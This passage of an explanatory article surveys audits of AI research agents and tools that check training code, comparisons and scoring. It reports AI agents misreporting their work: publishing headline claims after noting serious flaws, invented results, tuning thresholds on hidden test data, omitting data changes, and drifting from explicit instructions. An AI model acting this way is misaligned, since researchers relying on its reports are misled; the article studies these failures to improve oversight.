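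Stopping trials early can also make the worse optimizer look better, because the loss curves of two optimizers can cross late in training as the learning rate falls. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only finished runs.

### An audit of 800 agent runs

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined complete agent runs for errors, including the code, logs and data as well as the final reports. Its AutoResearchEval collection has 100 tasks from published papers. Eight agents each attempted every task once, giving 800 runs that averaged 92 steps. In the 70 open-ended tasks, the agent was told what researchers had believed and what remained unexplained, but not how the paper had answered the question. The other 30 tasks had a measurable target.

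Experts read complete runs, wrote down the failures they saw and grouped them into 45 patterns. Three of the experts then labelled the same 50 runs and refined the definitions until their agreement reached 0.85 on Cohen's kappa. An agent built on Claude Opus 5, which could open the files and repeat calculations, labelled all 800 runs. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75, compared with 0.53 for a language model that saw only the transcript.

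The judge found a missing or weak baseline, or a missing ablation, in 374 runs (46.8%), and a partial case in another 163. It found statistical misuse in 415 runs, such as a conclusion with no significance test or estimate of uncertainty. In the most common pattern, found in 660 runs (82.5%), the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and reported the conclusion anyway.

#### A broken baseline and a one-line fix

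One agent had to test whether a simple, interpretable model could forecast the heating and cooling load of buildings better than a deep network. Much of its work was careful. It used real energy data and split them strictly by time, so that the models could not train on future data. It reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower than that of an LSTM, a neural network for sequences.

But the LSTM had hardly learned anything. Its $R^2$, the share of the variation in the load that it explained, was 0.076, and a model that always predicts the average scores 0. The agent noted that values above 0.6 are typical. In its review of its own paper, it wrote that "the headline finding is therefore uninterpretable", but the abstract opened with the 22.4%.

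The agent could have retrained the LSTM. It could also have added one line of code for a persistence forecast, which predicts that the load will stay at its latest value. Comparing the simple model with this forecast would have shown whether the simple model was any good. It may not have been, because if the 22.4% refers to root-mean-square error, its $R^2$ was about 0.44, also below the typical range.

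Another forecasting run had a more lopsided comparison. Its tree-based model had an average error of 5.95%, compared with 48.79% for an LSTM, and the agent concluded that deep networks were unnecessary. But the agent had given only the tree-based model the load from 1, 3, 24 and 168 hours earlier as input features, and its analysis showed that the load one hour earlier was the most useful input. More tuning trials would probably not have made the comparison fair while the LSTM lacked that feature.

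#### Other misleading gains

A weak baseline can also make a useless method look impressive. One agent reported a 9.8-fold improvement in detecting objects in images after the score rose from 0.015 to 0.15 out of 1, but both detectors were practically useless. In another run, the agent kept the best of 15 configurations of its own control method but gave the baseline no comparable search. Even if the two methods were equally good, the best of 15 independent trials would beat a single baseline run by 1.7 standard deviations on average.

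Noise can be just as misleading. In a chemistry run, Claude Opus 4.8 reported a "robust" energy difference of 2.0 kilocalories per mole, but noted in its own review that individual estimates scattered by about 9 kilocalories per mole and that one seed had reversed the sign. In a run on detecting network attacks, an agent called the scoring service 128 times and kept the thresholds that gave the best results on the hidden test data. The final score was computed on the same data, so part of the reported gain came from this selection.

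#### How far to trust the counts

The 374 runs are a rough count of baseline problems. The label also covers missing ablations, and Fei and colleagues apply it to an agent that spent its remaining time on the wrong sub-problem. But they file the first load-forecasting case under a different label, which is for evidence that an agent noticed but ignored. The patterns with 374 and 660 runs also belong to a group that they consider harder to judge, and they report the judge's accuracy only for all patterns together.

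The judge may also have over-reported faults, because its instructions called for 25 to 40 separate issues in most runs and an automatic checker rejected reports with too few. On the 50 shared runs, though, 85% of the judge's labels matched the experts' labels and covered 81% of them, so the judge assigned slightly fewer labels than the experts did. The quota therefore didn't make the judge harsher than the experts, but they used the same rubric and could also have been too harsh.

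The figure of 660 partly reflects the assignment. After writing its paper, the agent had to add a review naming the weakest point and the evidence that would change the verdict. The published instructions told it to hedge a weak conclusion but not to run new experiments or repair the flaw, so an agent that followed them closely could easily leave a serious criticism at the end of an unchanged paper. The number might be much lower if the agent were sent back to work after each review.

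Most of the tasks came from fields such as biology, chemistry and geophysics, where agents often built their own simulated data. Agents have less opportunity to do that when they run a sweep on an existing training script, so the rates don't predict how often a sweep goes wrong. But the forecasting cases involve ordinary model training, and similar ones could occur in any automated comparison.

### Two unpublished research questions

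*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied far fewer runs but had experts judge each one. It gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, and researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. One question was whether changes to a language model's parameters can measure and control its personality traits. The other was how to detect when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from data tables, becomes less accurate on new data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for GPUs.

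The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing GPU machines that kept crashing. People fixed a bug in the agent program, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures in the logs. The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires and relied on small synthetic or hand-picked datasets. When reviews criticised the design, they added caveats instead of building a better test. They corrected details but never dropped a failing approach to start again. They managed their resources badly, leaving more than half of the model budget unspent. As the days passed, they also stopped following explicit instructions, such as the paper's length limit.

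Baselines mattered in both projects. In the personality study, the agent first wrote a paper based on an unfair comparison with a rival method. It trained the rival with an identical training budget only after an AI reviewer had rejected the draft. The result overturned the paper's main claim, and the agent accepted it.

In the TabPFN study, the agent's detector beat two earlier methods on synthetic data. The agent had written its own version of one of them, D3M, although the original code was public. The reviewer asked for a comparison with the original, since a rewrite can easily be weaker. On real data, the detector's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 (0.5 is chance), and the agent didn't test the two earlier methods there.

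Most of the errors in these runs were the opposite of false gains. In the TabPFN run, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours based on small experiments, then argued that no signal inside the model could beat existing methods. With one run per version, a change that improves the score by one standard deviation of seed noise still looks worse 24% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to inflate results, and the agents often dropped attractive claims when a test failed.

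The rejections are therefore weak evidence about routine sweeps, which need neither an original idea nor a publishable paper. The study also covers only two questions, and the graders, who had already answered those questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the papers. But the underpowered tests are relevant to any automated experiment, and the unspent budget suggests that a lack of money wasn't the main cause.

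### Newer models and equal tuning budgets

Better models won't necessarily avoid these mistakes. In AutoResearchEval, stronger models invented fewer results but showed no similar improvement on baseline problems. The judge found invented results in 3 of 100 runs each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 36 for Qwen3.7-Max. The count for baseline problems was 47 for Opus 4.8 and 48 for the much weaker GPT-5-mini, with the other models between 36 and 64.

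Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent improved on the first attempt by finding a real dataset, but its experiments were again too small. It spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying different ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. The researchers also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the original agent's instructions using logs from pilot runs. Fable 5 also mistook noise for a pattern when it made broad changes based on a single example.

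Prime Intellect's optimizer runs give the reply more support, since the stronger models there checked close results on several seeds. But the contest's rules already required eight runs for every record. Newer models may follow a statistical procedure well when someone else has set it up, and still neglect to set one up themselves. Neither audit tested Fable 5 on the research tasks, so the results don't show whether it would do better.

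The other response is to give every method the same tuning budget. Soap's relatively accurate claim supports this, as does the personality study, where an equal training budget showed that the claim was false. Equal tuning budgets also remove the expected lead of 1.1 standard deviations in the opening example, but they don't remove luck. If two equally good methods get five trials each, their best scores still differ by more than one standard deviation over a quarter of the time.

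Giving each method the same number of trials can also favour one side. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) compared tuning only Adam's learning rate with tuning all its hyperparameters. On classification tasks, tuning only the learning rate gave better average results with up to 16 trials. With more trials, tuning everything did better on several datasets. A benchmark with ten trials per method would therefore tend to favour methods with few hyperparameters or good defaults.

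Even careful studies can produce conflicting rankings. Semenov and colleagues ranked Mars above Muon, while Wen and colleagues, publishing at about the same time, found the reverse. Wen's team attributes most of the disagreement to batch size, which depends partly on the available hardware. The most thoroughly tuned experiments by Semenov's team used at most 100,000 tokens per batch, while Wen's team used at least 400,000. Both rankings could be correct for the conditions in which they were measured.

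*Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026) retuned published baselines for a collection of physics simulations and found the original figures too weak for comparing architectures. It recommends equal tuning effort but cautions that the results still support only limited conclusions. If a run stops while its error is still falling, the score reflects what the model achieved within that budget, not the best it could do. The paper advises against using its own improved figures as targets for claims about better architectures.

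For an agent, an equal budget also has to include the trials it used to develop the new method. In Karpathy's loop, the baseline runs once and the edited script may run hundreds of times. If an agent spends 100 trials adding and adjusting a new component, a fair test requires tuning the old script for another 100 trials, which takes about eight more hours at twelve trials an hour.

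## Fault-injection tests of automated checks on training code

Software can now automatically run the few quick tests that careful researchers run on new training code before they trust its scores. Developers can measure how well such software works through fault injection, which means planting known bugs in correct code and counting how many the software catches. One library from 2026 caught 78% of the bugs planted in models that were not used to develop it. It would catch a much smaller share of real silent bugs, because most of them are in parts of the program that the library never runs.

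### The classic checks and why they work

An untrained classifier knows nothing about its data, so it should give each of $C$ classes a probability of about $1/C$. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right class. It should therefore start near

$$-\ln\frac{1}{C} = \ln C$$

An untrained classifier with ten classes should start with a cross-entropy loss near ln 10, or 2.30. If the loss starts at 4.61 instead, the model may have 100 outputs, because ln 100 is 4.61. Alternatively, the starting weights may be too large, which makes the untrained model assign high probabilities to mostly wrong classes. For a language model, the classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, so the loss should start near 9.01 with 8,192 tokens.

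The formula doesn't apply to an already trained model, whose loss should start near that of the published model. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check the training of language models. In one case, the loading code had swapped the rows and columns of some weight matrices in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The matrices were square, so checking their shapes couldn't reveal the swap. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, which is worse than random guessing for any vocabulary of fewer than 26 million tokens. The loss then fell, and the run passed an automatic check that tested only whether training was stable.

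Another classic check is to train repeatedly on one small batch. A network with millions of parameters can memorise 16 examples, so the loss should fall almost to zero. If it doesn't, something is blocking learning, such as a learning rate of zero. But memorising a few examples is so easy that a faulty network can often still do it, so this check misses many bugs.

Running a single training step can also show whether every parameter that should be trained receives a gradient and then changes. If a parameter has no gradient, the model may never use its layer, or the code may block gradients somewhere between it and the loss. If it has a gradient but doesn't change, the fault is probably in the optimizer. This happens when a developer replaces a model's last layer after creating the optimizer, which still holds the old layer's parameters.

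Rounding can also stop parameters from changing. Wen and colleagues at Amazon describe a run whose loss looked normal although 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed stayed the same. The run stored its weights in a 16-bit format, in which neighbouring numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. The optimizer typically moves a weight by about the learning rate, 0.000005, per step, so a weight near 0.02 rounds back to its old value.

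In most models, the prediction for one example should not depend on the other examples in the batch. A program can test this by replacing the first example with a copy of the second and checking whether any of the other examples' outputs change. If they do, the code is mixing examples. A typical cause is a recurrent layer that receives its data in the wrong layout and reads across the batch instead of step by step through each sequence.

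Every input should also affect the output. A program can check this for numerical inputs by calculating the gradient of the output with respect to each one. If the gradient is zero for every example, the model probably doesn't use that input. Words have no such gradient, so the program moves them from one example to another and checks whether the output changes.

### torchtest2 and its planted bugs

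*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) packages these tests as an open-source PyTorch library. One call runs up to 18 checks on a single batch and then restores the model to its earlier state. To calculate gradients, the library has to reduce the model's outputs to one number, so it multiplies each output by a random number and adds the results. If it added the outputs directly, a classifier's probabilities would always sum to 1, making every gradient zero and every parameter look disconnected.

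Gwardys planted 17 kinds of silent bug in correct models, such as a layer that the model never calls or a last layer that the optimizer doesn't include. A harmless change that should raise no alarm served as a control. Gwardys developed the library on 103 models, then froze its code and ran it on 191 models from other families of architecture. Fifteen of the 17 kinds applied to these models, which gave 2,561 faulty models.

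A tool got credit for a bug only if it failed the faulty model and passed the correct version. Without this rule, a tool that failed every model would score 100%. The rule matters most for torchtest, an older library, which failed 24% of the correct models. It would have detected 64% of the bugs if every alarm counted, but it detected 40% under this rule.

The training monitor in the comparison detected 48%. It imitates AutoTrainer and DeepDiagnosis, two programs that watch a training run for symptoms such as exploding gradients, weights that never change or a loss that doesn't fall. The originals work with Keras, so Gwardys rewrote their rules for PyTorch and chose new thresholds, and the originals might do better or worse. (An earlier tool, which *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) describes, combines such monitoring with checks before and after training.)

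The overall detection rates hide large differences between bugs. This table gives the percentage of faulty models that each method detected among the 191 unseen ones:

| Planted bug | torchtest2 | torchtest | Training monitor | Overfitting one batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer never called | 94 | 76 | 87 | 0 |
| Learning rate of zero | 94 | 76 | 87 | 96 |
| Examples mixed inside the network | 61 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
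| Half of the input features ignored | 98 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Frozen layer still trains | 94 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Starting weights ten times too large | 16 | 3 | 29 | 0 |
| Random dropout still active in evaluation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| All planted bugs | 78 | 40 | 48 | 22 |

Trying to overfit one batch works well for detecting faults that stop the whole model from learning, but it misses a layer that the model never calls, because the other layers can memorise the batch without it. The monitor and the older library almost never detect mixed examples or ignored inputs, which don't stop the loss from falling.

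Active dropout gets a score of 0 partly because torchtest2 reports it as a warning rather than a failure, since some models intentionally use dropout during evaluation. When warnings count, torchtest2 detects active dropout in 70% of the models and detects 90% of all planted bugs. For the bugs with a score of 94%, most of the apparent misses come from the scoring rule, which gives no credit for finding a bug in the models that torchtest2 had already failed when they were correct, about 6% of the total.

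#### False alarms and running time

Of the 191 unseen models, 14 failed a check in at least one of three runs with different seeds. Gwardys inspected each failure and found that eight were correct findings, five were false alarms and one came from shrinking the model for the test. The correct findings included three models from Hugging Face, a large public collection, that ignored the attention mask. The mask should hide the padding in short texts, but in these models the padding changed the predictions.

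Warnings are much more common. With one seed, 23% of the unseen models got at least one warning or failure, often for something their designers had intended. Gwardys therefore suggests looking for warnings that appear after a change. A keep-or-revert loop suits this well, because the agent can compare each edited script with the last version it kept.

The rate of false alarms was low only after several fixes. An early version passed its own tests and a trial on random architectures, but then flagged 21 of the 103 development models. The fixed version flagged four. One of these, an image model called GCViT in a popular library, had a real bug. The model cuts each image into windows and gives each window some information about the whole image. For two images of two windows each, the code supplied this information in the order 1, 2, 1, 2, but the windows were in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, so half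 of them got information about the wrong image. The predictions for an image therefore depended on which others were in its batch, and changing the evaluation batch size could change the model's score.

Running all the checks took a median of one second and at most ten. For a language model with 91 million parameters, it took six seconds, which is 2% of a five-minute trial. An agent could run the checks before every trial on Karpathy's script, whose model is about half that size, without losing much time.

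### Why planted bugs overstate success on real ones

Gwardys also looked at two collections of real bugs. The first contains 28 PyTorch cases from the question site Stack Overflow. Thirteen of them crash, six are questions rather than bugs, and nine are silent bugs, of which only three were of a kind the library could detect. The second contains 18 silent training errors that Jiang and colleagues published with TrainCheck, a tool that monitors complete training runs. Again, the library could detect only three of these kinds of errors. Gwardys could reproduce five of the six detectable bugs for the library, and it flagged all five, three of them only with warnings.

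Excluding crashes and questions, the library could potentially detect six of the 27 real silent bugs, or 22%. If it detected 78% of such bugs, it would find about 17% of all silent bugs. This estimate is very rough because it rests on so few bugs, but it is far below the headline figure.

The main reason is that torchtest2 performs its own training step on the model instead of running the script's training loop, so it can't detect a failure to clear old gradients in that loop, or mistakes in data loading or communication between GPUs. The ignored loss and pooling settings in Li's campaign would also have gone undetected, because the resulting models were sound, even though they weren't the ones the agents had asked for.

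The result therefore depends largely on which bugs were planted. Gwardys lists at least one check designed to catch each kind of planted bug, and every kind can show up in a test of a model and one batch. If half the planted bugs had been in the training loop, the library would have detected about 39% of the total. The 95% interval for its detection rate, from 75% to 80%, accounts for the choice of models but not for the kinds of bug.

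Planted bugs are also usually active from the first step, while some real ones appear much later. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one in a ByteDance run on more than a thousand GPUs. A timing fault in GPU code corrupted a few rows of a table, but only when rare token patterns occurred. The first alert came after more than 3,000 steps, and experts spent five days on it without progress. A test on one ordinary batch would probably not trigger such a fault.

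Developers also remove many easy bugs before anyone collects them. They rarely take more than a day to remove a bug that stops a model from learning, but a bug that makes the model slightly worse can remain for months. Gwardys cites a 2024 study by Jahangirova and colleagues, in which only a minority of the faults in five public test collections met the study's conditions for realism. Planted bugs are more useful for comparing tools on the same faults than for predicting how many real faults a tool will catch.

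### Rules learned from correct runs

TrainCheck covers more of the program than torchtest2 because it watches a real training run, including the loop. Nobody has to write its checks by hand. It infers them from programs that people already trust, such as PyTorch's official examples:

1. It records the library calls that a correct program makes and the changes to its model and optimizer. To save space, it stores a short fingerprint of each array instead of the numbers.
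2. It proposes rules from a small set of templates. One template states that two variables always have equal values. Another states that certain calls always happen in a fixed order.
3. For each rule, it looks for a condition that separates the cases where the rule held from those where it didn't. If it finds none, it drops the rule.
4. In a new run, it records only what the remaining rules need and reports every violation.

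For example, TrainCheck can learn from a correct run that each optimizer step changes the parameters and that the loop clears the gradients before computing new ones.

The bug in BLOOM, where copies of the same layer drifted apart on different GPUs, shows why the conditions on a rule matter. Training frameworks copy only a few small layers onto each GPU and split the large ones between GPUs, so the rule that parameters on different GPUs are equal held in only about one of 39 comparisons in the reference run. An ordinary statistical filter would have dropped the rule, but TrainCheck kept it for layers that the framework had not split. In a reproduction of the bug, TrainCheck raised an alarm in the third training step, one step after the faulty code first took effect.

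#### Results on real errors

Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real errors they had reproduced. It detected 18, each within one training iteration of the fault taking effect. Detectors that checked the loss and accuracy for spikes, stalls and unusual values found only two. One of the errors TrainCheck missed was a run that stopped early because the program had miscalculated the number of steps; TrainCheck doesn't track ordinary Python numbers. The other was a fault in saving the model that involved a temporary variable, which TrainCheck doesn't track either.

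This is stronger evidence than a test on planted bugs, but 90% is probably still too high an estimate for silent bugs in general. People had already diagnosed these 20 errors, and Jiang and colleagues chose the rule templates after studying real errors. Six of the 20 came from their own earlier survey. This objection applies less to their work on unresolved problem reports, because nobody knew the causes in advance. In that work, TrainCheck helped find six new bugs, three of which developers have fixed.

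The team measured false alarms on 63 programs with no known bugs. The false-alarm rate stayed below 2% when TrainCheck learned its rules from five or six similar programs, and below 5% with two or three. But six programs can produce about 3,000 rules, and if 2% of those gave a false alarm, a user would get 60 false reports about a correct program. Jiang and colleagues cut the list to the 100 most important rules, which would reduce the false reports to two at the same rate.

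False alarms can be far more common when the reference program is very different from the program being checked. In one investigation, the team applied rules from a single graph-network example to a language model. TrainCheck reported 100 violations, 52 of which pointed to the real fault, an optimizer updating the wrong parameters. Many of the others concerned a missing ReLU, which this language model doesn't use. An ablation could cause the same kind of false alarm because it removes a component on purpose.

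#### Choosing reference runs for a sweep

TrainCheck's main requirement is good reference runs. Jiang and colleagues took the 18 errors it can detect and measured how often it still found them with fewer or less suitable references. It found 91% with two runs of the same program under other settings, 82% with two similar programs, and 76% with five random tutorials.

Earlier trials in a sweep seem ideal as references for TrainCheck because every trial runs the same program with different settings, but they are good references only if they are correct. If they all share a bug, TrainCheck can learn the faulty behaviour as a rule and then raise an alarm when someone fixes it. At least one reference should therefore come from outside the sweep or from a version that a person has checked.

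TrainCheck usually slows training by less than 2%, though very small models can take up to 1.6 times as long. Learning the rules from the largest set of records took 38 hours, but a team needs to do this only once per set. The tool can't analyse code that PyTorch's compiler has optimised, which is a more serious restriction for fast training scripts. *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (Jiang and Huang, 2026) presents TrainCheck as an open-source framework, so an agent could install it and run it on an uncompiled copy of the script.

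### Comparison with a trusted version

When a program splits a model across several GPUs, the most direct check is to compare it with a simpler version that runs on one. *TTrace* describes a tool that gives both versions the same starting parameters and the same data and runs each for one training step. The tool then puts the pieces from the different GPUs back together and compares the outputs and gradients of each layer:

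$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\|A-B\|}{\|A\|}$$

Here $A$ is an array from the single-GPU version and $B$ is the corresponding array from the distributed version. The bars denote the size of an array, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Two correct versions still differ slightly, because they add numbers in a different order and round the results. TTrace estimates the size of this difference by running the single-GPU version twice, the second time with random changes to the input about the size of one rounding error. The difference between the two runs shows how much rounding errors grow through the layers. In the paper's examples, the bugs caused errors around 100 times as large as rounding did.

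TTrace detected all 11 known bugs that its developers reproduced from NVIDIA's training libraries. When they tried many ways of dividing the work between GPUs, it also found the three new bugs described earlier. It detected one of the known bugs in 54 seconds, while the usual method of comparing loss curves took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to show a 3% difference. To find the faulty layer, TTrace can give each layer a fresh input that is identical in both versions, so that an error in one layer doesn't spread to the next.

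The comparison relies on the trusted version being correct. If both versions share faulty code, their results agree and the bug stays hidden. The single-GPU version must also fit in one GPU's memory, which usually means testing a smaller model. The published tool works only with two NVIDIA libraries.

ByteDance's OpGuard is stricter. It removes avoidable sources of randomness and then requires two runs to match bit for bit, so the first difference shows where to look for a bug. Zhou and colleagues report that it has helped diagnose 20 bugs in production, often in minutes instead of days. It is of little use for comparing two trials in a sweep, which differ on purpose, but it would suit checking an agent's edits that are meant to make the code faster without changing the calculation.

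### Where the checks fit in a sweep

| | torchtest2 | TrainCheck | TTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | the model and one batch | one or more correct reference runs | a trusted version on one GPU |
| When it can run | before every trial | during every trial | before the sweep, and after changes to how GPUs share the work |
| Time | about a second | usually under 2% of training time | 54 seconds in one example |
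| Main evidence | 78% of 2,561 planted bugs | 18 of 20 real errors | 11 of 11 known bugs, 3 new ones |

The detection rates in the table can't be used to rank the tools, because each tool was tested on different bugs. The tools mostly cover different parts of the program, so a large sweep on many GPUs could use all three. TTrace isn't useful for a loop on one GPU, such as Karpathy's, because there is nothing for it to compare. An agent there could run torchtest2 after each edit and TrainCheck for the first few steps of a trial. If the agent changes only a learning rate, it can skip most of the model checks, but it's still worth checking that the new value reaches the optimizer.

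### Checks in the hands of an agent

Researchers evaluated torchtest2, TrainCheck and TTrace on collections of programs and bugs, not inside an agent's experiment loop. Plumbline, the system at Amazon, comes closest to such a test. There, a coding agent runs checks on newly released language models before other teams train them.

The agent decides which checks to run and in what order, but it can't change the rules for passing them. A human reviewer approves its plan, and a second agent reconstructs each finding from the raw records before the reviewer confirms it. In September and October 2026, this process found 61 problems in three training frameworks and five models, 32 of them silent. Checks that compare one part of the training with a trusted reference were the first to find 29 of the silent problems. Checks of whether whole runs were stable were the first to find only one, and at least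 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed those checks.

One of the silent problems was in the data. When calculating the loss for GLM-5.3-Flash, the code left out the token that ends a reply, so the model never learned when to stop, even though its loss fell as usual. torchtest2 would not have detected this, because nothing was wrong with the model itself.

Plumbline also uses fault injection on its own checks. Where a tolerance for rounding errors could hide a fault, the check plants that fault in a copy of its input and passes only if it catches the fault. A check that can't finish its comparison counts as inconclusive, not as a pass. An agent could use both ideas in a sweep, for example by planting a known bug in a copy of the script each night to confirm that the checks still work.

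Some margins are small. One check fails a layer if its error is more than four times the measured noise. Correct runs reached 3.44 times, and the faulty runs that the check caught started at 4.35. Nobody knows how many bugs Plumbline missed, because nobody planted a known number in the frameworks. The 61 problems include only those the reviewer confirmed, so the total doesn't show how often the agent was wrong.

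Working without a reviewer is harder, because the agent must also act on what the checks find. It may not do so, since agents in the 800 runs that Fei and colleagues audited often identified a serious flaw in their work and reported the conclusion anyway. A test for sweeps could plant bugs in the training script before an overnight run and give only half the agents access to the checks. It should count the bugs that agents repaired before reporting a result, because detecting a bug doesn't correct the score.

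## Checks on the comparison and the written result

Correct training code can still lead to a false conclusion if there is a fault in the comparison between runs or in the report. Most checks for such faults need only a short script or a few extra runs. Some have measured detection rates, and the others are supported by reasoning about which faults would change the outcome of the test.

### Settings and scoring

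The simplest check is to change one setting and confirm that the run changes. The agent trains for a few steps with each of two values, keeping the seed and everything else the same, and compares the parameters afterwards. If they are identical, the code ignores the setting. Comparing the loss at the first step isn't enough, because the script calculates that loss before the learning rate has had any effect. GPU arithmetic can also vary slightly, so the agent should repeat one run unchanged and count a setting as working only if changing it makes a bigger difference to the parameters than the difference between the two identical runs. For the 14 hyperparameters in Karpathy's script, this takes 16 short runs.

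This check would have exposed the ignored loss and pooling settings in Li's campaign, though this is inferred from how the bugs worked, not from a measured detection rate.

Comparing configurations is an easier but weaker check. *ATTUNE* (2026) describes an agent that speeds up language-model training. Before each run, a program compares the new settings with the baseline's, after all defaults have taken effect, because one option can silently change others. *LoopTitan* (2026), a study of language-model architecture, uses a similar program to compare each run's recorded configuration, code version and data with a written plan. The program reports every difference the researchers did not declare, which suits ablations, where only one thing should differ. But a recorded configuration can't show whether the code used those settings, which was the problem in Li's campaign.

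Scoring code needs its own tests. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) tests evaluators on cases with known answers. An agent that did nothing must fail, and the reference solution must pass. Scoring a run twice must give the same verdict and leave the data unchanged. Chen planted seven kinds of defect. The tests found 54 of the 57 faulty versions and raised no false alarm on the repaired evaluator.

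The tests also found a real fault in how Chen's scoring program worked with a popular agent benchmark. The benchmark calculates the expected result by running the reference solution on a database, which it doesn't restore afterwards. Chen's program scored the runs after this step, so it graded the data left by the reference solution instead of the agent's. Correcting the fault lowered the measured success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. The drop ranged from 24 to 34 points depending on the agent, enough to change which agent came first, and a similar fault could change which configuration wins a sweep.

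An agent can run the equivalent tests on a training script without any training. Submitting the true labels as predictions should give a perfect score, and a constant prediction should score at chance. A saved model should get the same score with a batch size of 1 as with 64. This last test would probably have exposed the padding fault in Li's evaluation.

Language models can also compare a benchmark's files with one another. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models check 50 bioinformatics tasks for contradictions between each task's instructions, reference solution and scoring script. Together, the models found 20 of the 24 problems that experts had identified, for under $15. The study doesn't establish how many of their other findings were false alarms.

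Huai and colleagues built a simpler audit into AgentHPOBench. Before scoring, it checks that the baseline and all required attempts are on record and that the program extracted the right metric. It did not exclude the language-model task with the suspiciously identical losses.

### Baselines and noise

Before comparing a new method with a published one, an agent should run the published method with its original settings and confirm that it reaches its published score, within seed noise. The case for this check also rests on reasoning. A lower score may be due to a problem in the original paper. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites an attempt to replicate 18 published studies of language models that fully reproduced none of the studies whose code ran. A matching score doesn't prove that the baseline is well tuned, as the widely copied GPT-3 settings for AdamW showed.

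Reproduction can also reveal that the agent made the experiment smaller without saying so. *Beyond Execution* (2026) describes an auditor that checks for this by comparing an agent's work with a reference experiment. An agent that lacks computing time or a needed file may run something that works but no longer tests the original claim.

To measure noise, the agent trains the baseline several times with different seeds and compares those runs as if they came from different methods. Its rule for declaring a difference should rarely flag these pairs. *ATTUNE* reports that an existing check on loss curves failed this test, rejecting 151 of 702 pairs of runs of the same recipe (22%). An agent that relied on this check would reject about one harmless change in five, so *ATTUNE* records the check's result but doesn't act on it.

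A few runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. If scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation calculated from five runs has an error of about 35%, and one from ten runs about 24%.

### Leaked data

To test for overlap between data splits, a program calculates a short fingerprint of every example and looks for matches between the training and test data, but this finds only exact copies. To find near-copies, the program must search for the training example closest to each test example. If people or devices contribute several rows each, it should also check whether any person or device appears in both splits. Exact matching would have missed the planted shortcuts in BaitBench, which used near-copies and repeated devices. In Li's campaign, comparing video names would probably have been enough.

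Shuffling the labels tests more of the pipeline. The agent assigns the labels to examples at random, trains as usual and confirms that the score falls to chance, which is 50% for two equally common classes. With 1,000 test examples, luck typically moves the score by about 1.6 points, so 55% would be a clear sign of a problem.

The agent has to shuffle the labels before it splits the data. Suppose a loading bug fills 30% of the test set with training examples. After an early shuffle, each of these examples has the same random label in both sets. A model that memorises its training data then scores about 65%, because it gets the 30% right from memory and half of the rest by luck. If the agent shuffles only the training labels, the memorised labels no longer match those in the test set, so the score falls to 50% and the bug stays hidden. Even an early shuffle misses a column that contains the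 answer, because the column stays unchanged and no longer matches the shuffled labels.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, used a related test to check whether two systems that write complete research papers trained on test data. They secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a properly trained and tested model could score no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data, but four of 20 runs by one of them, The AI Scientist v2, reported scores between 97% and 100%. In those runs, the system had often used only part of the supplied data or generated its own, and its papers sometimes failed to mention this.

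### The Philadelphia Fed's loop

To check whether a configuration won by chance, the agent or a researcher retrains it and the baseline with new seeds and scores both on data not used in the search. The search must have no access to those scores. When Luo and colleagues reversed the test scores of five candidate projects, The AI Scientist v2 chose the one with the worst training and validation results 49% of the time, up from 0%.

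*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) builds this rule into a version of Karpathy's loop. Shin keeps Karpathy's written instructions, fixed evaluator, single editable script and log of every attempt, and adds a holdout, a separate dataset that the researcher uses once, after the search has ended.

The agent's task was to combine 23 forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. A simple average is hard to beat. A published method called peLASSO drops some forecasters and pulls the weights of the others towards equality, but nobody had a reliable rule for choosing its two settings in real time, so the agent was to find one. When the script used the simple average, the evaluator returned exactly the published error, so the search started from a reproduced baseline.

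Three independent searches ran 661 experiments on data up to 2016. Shin added the data for 2017 to 2025 only afterwards. The table shows each winner's error relative to the simple average, so values below 1 are better:

| | Search data | 2017–2025 | 2017–2025 without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Run 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Run 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

Run 3's winner was 19% better than the average during the search but 9% worse on the holdout. Run 2's advantage shrank from 49% to 19%. With only 36 quarters of new data, neither surviving gain is statistically significant. The language model's training data may also have included information about the economy after 2016, so the holdout may not have been entirely unseen.

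The log shows choices that could not be seen in the final scores. The instructions prohibited combining peLASSO with other methods, but they also encouraged the agent to combine near-misses and to try more radical ideas if it got stuck. All three runs began with rules for the two settings and then drifted from the assignment. Run 1 moved towards weighting forecasters by their past performance. Run 2 ended with a method that ranks forecasters and corrects their bias. Run 3 stayed closest to the assignment but eventually blended in another technique.

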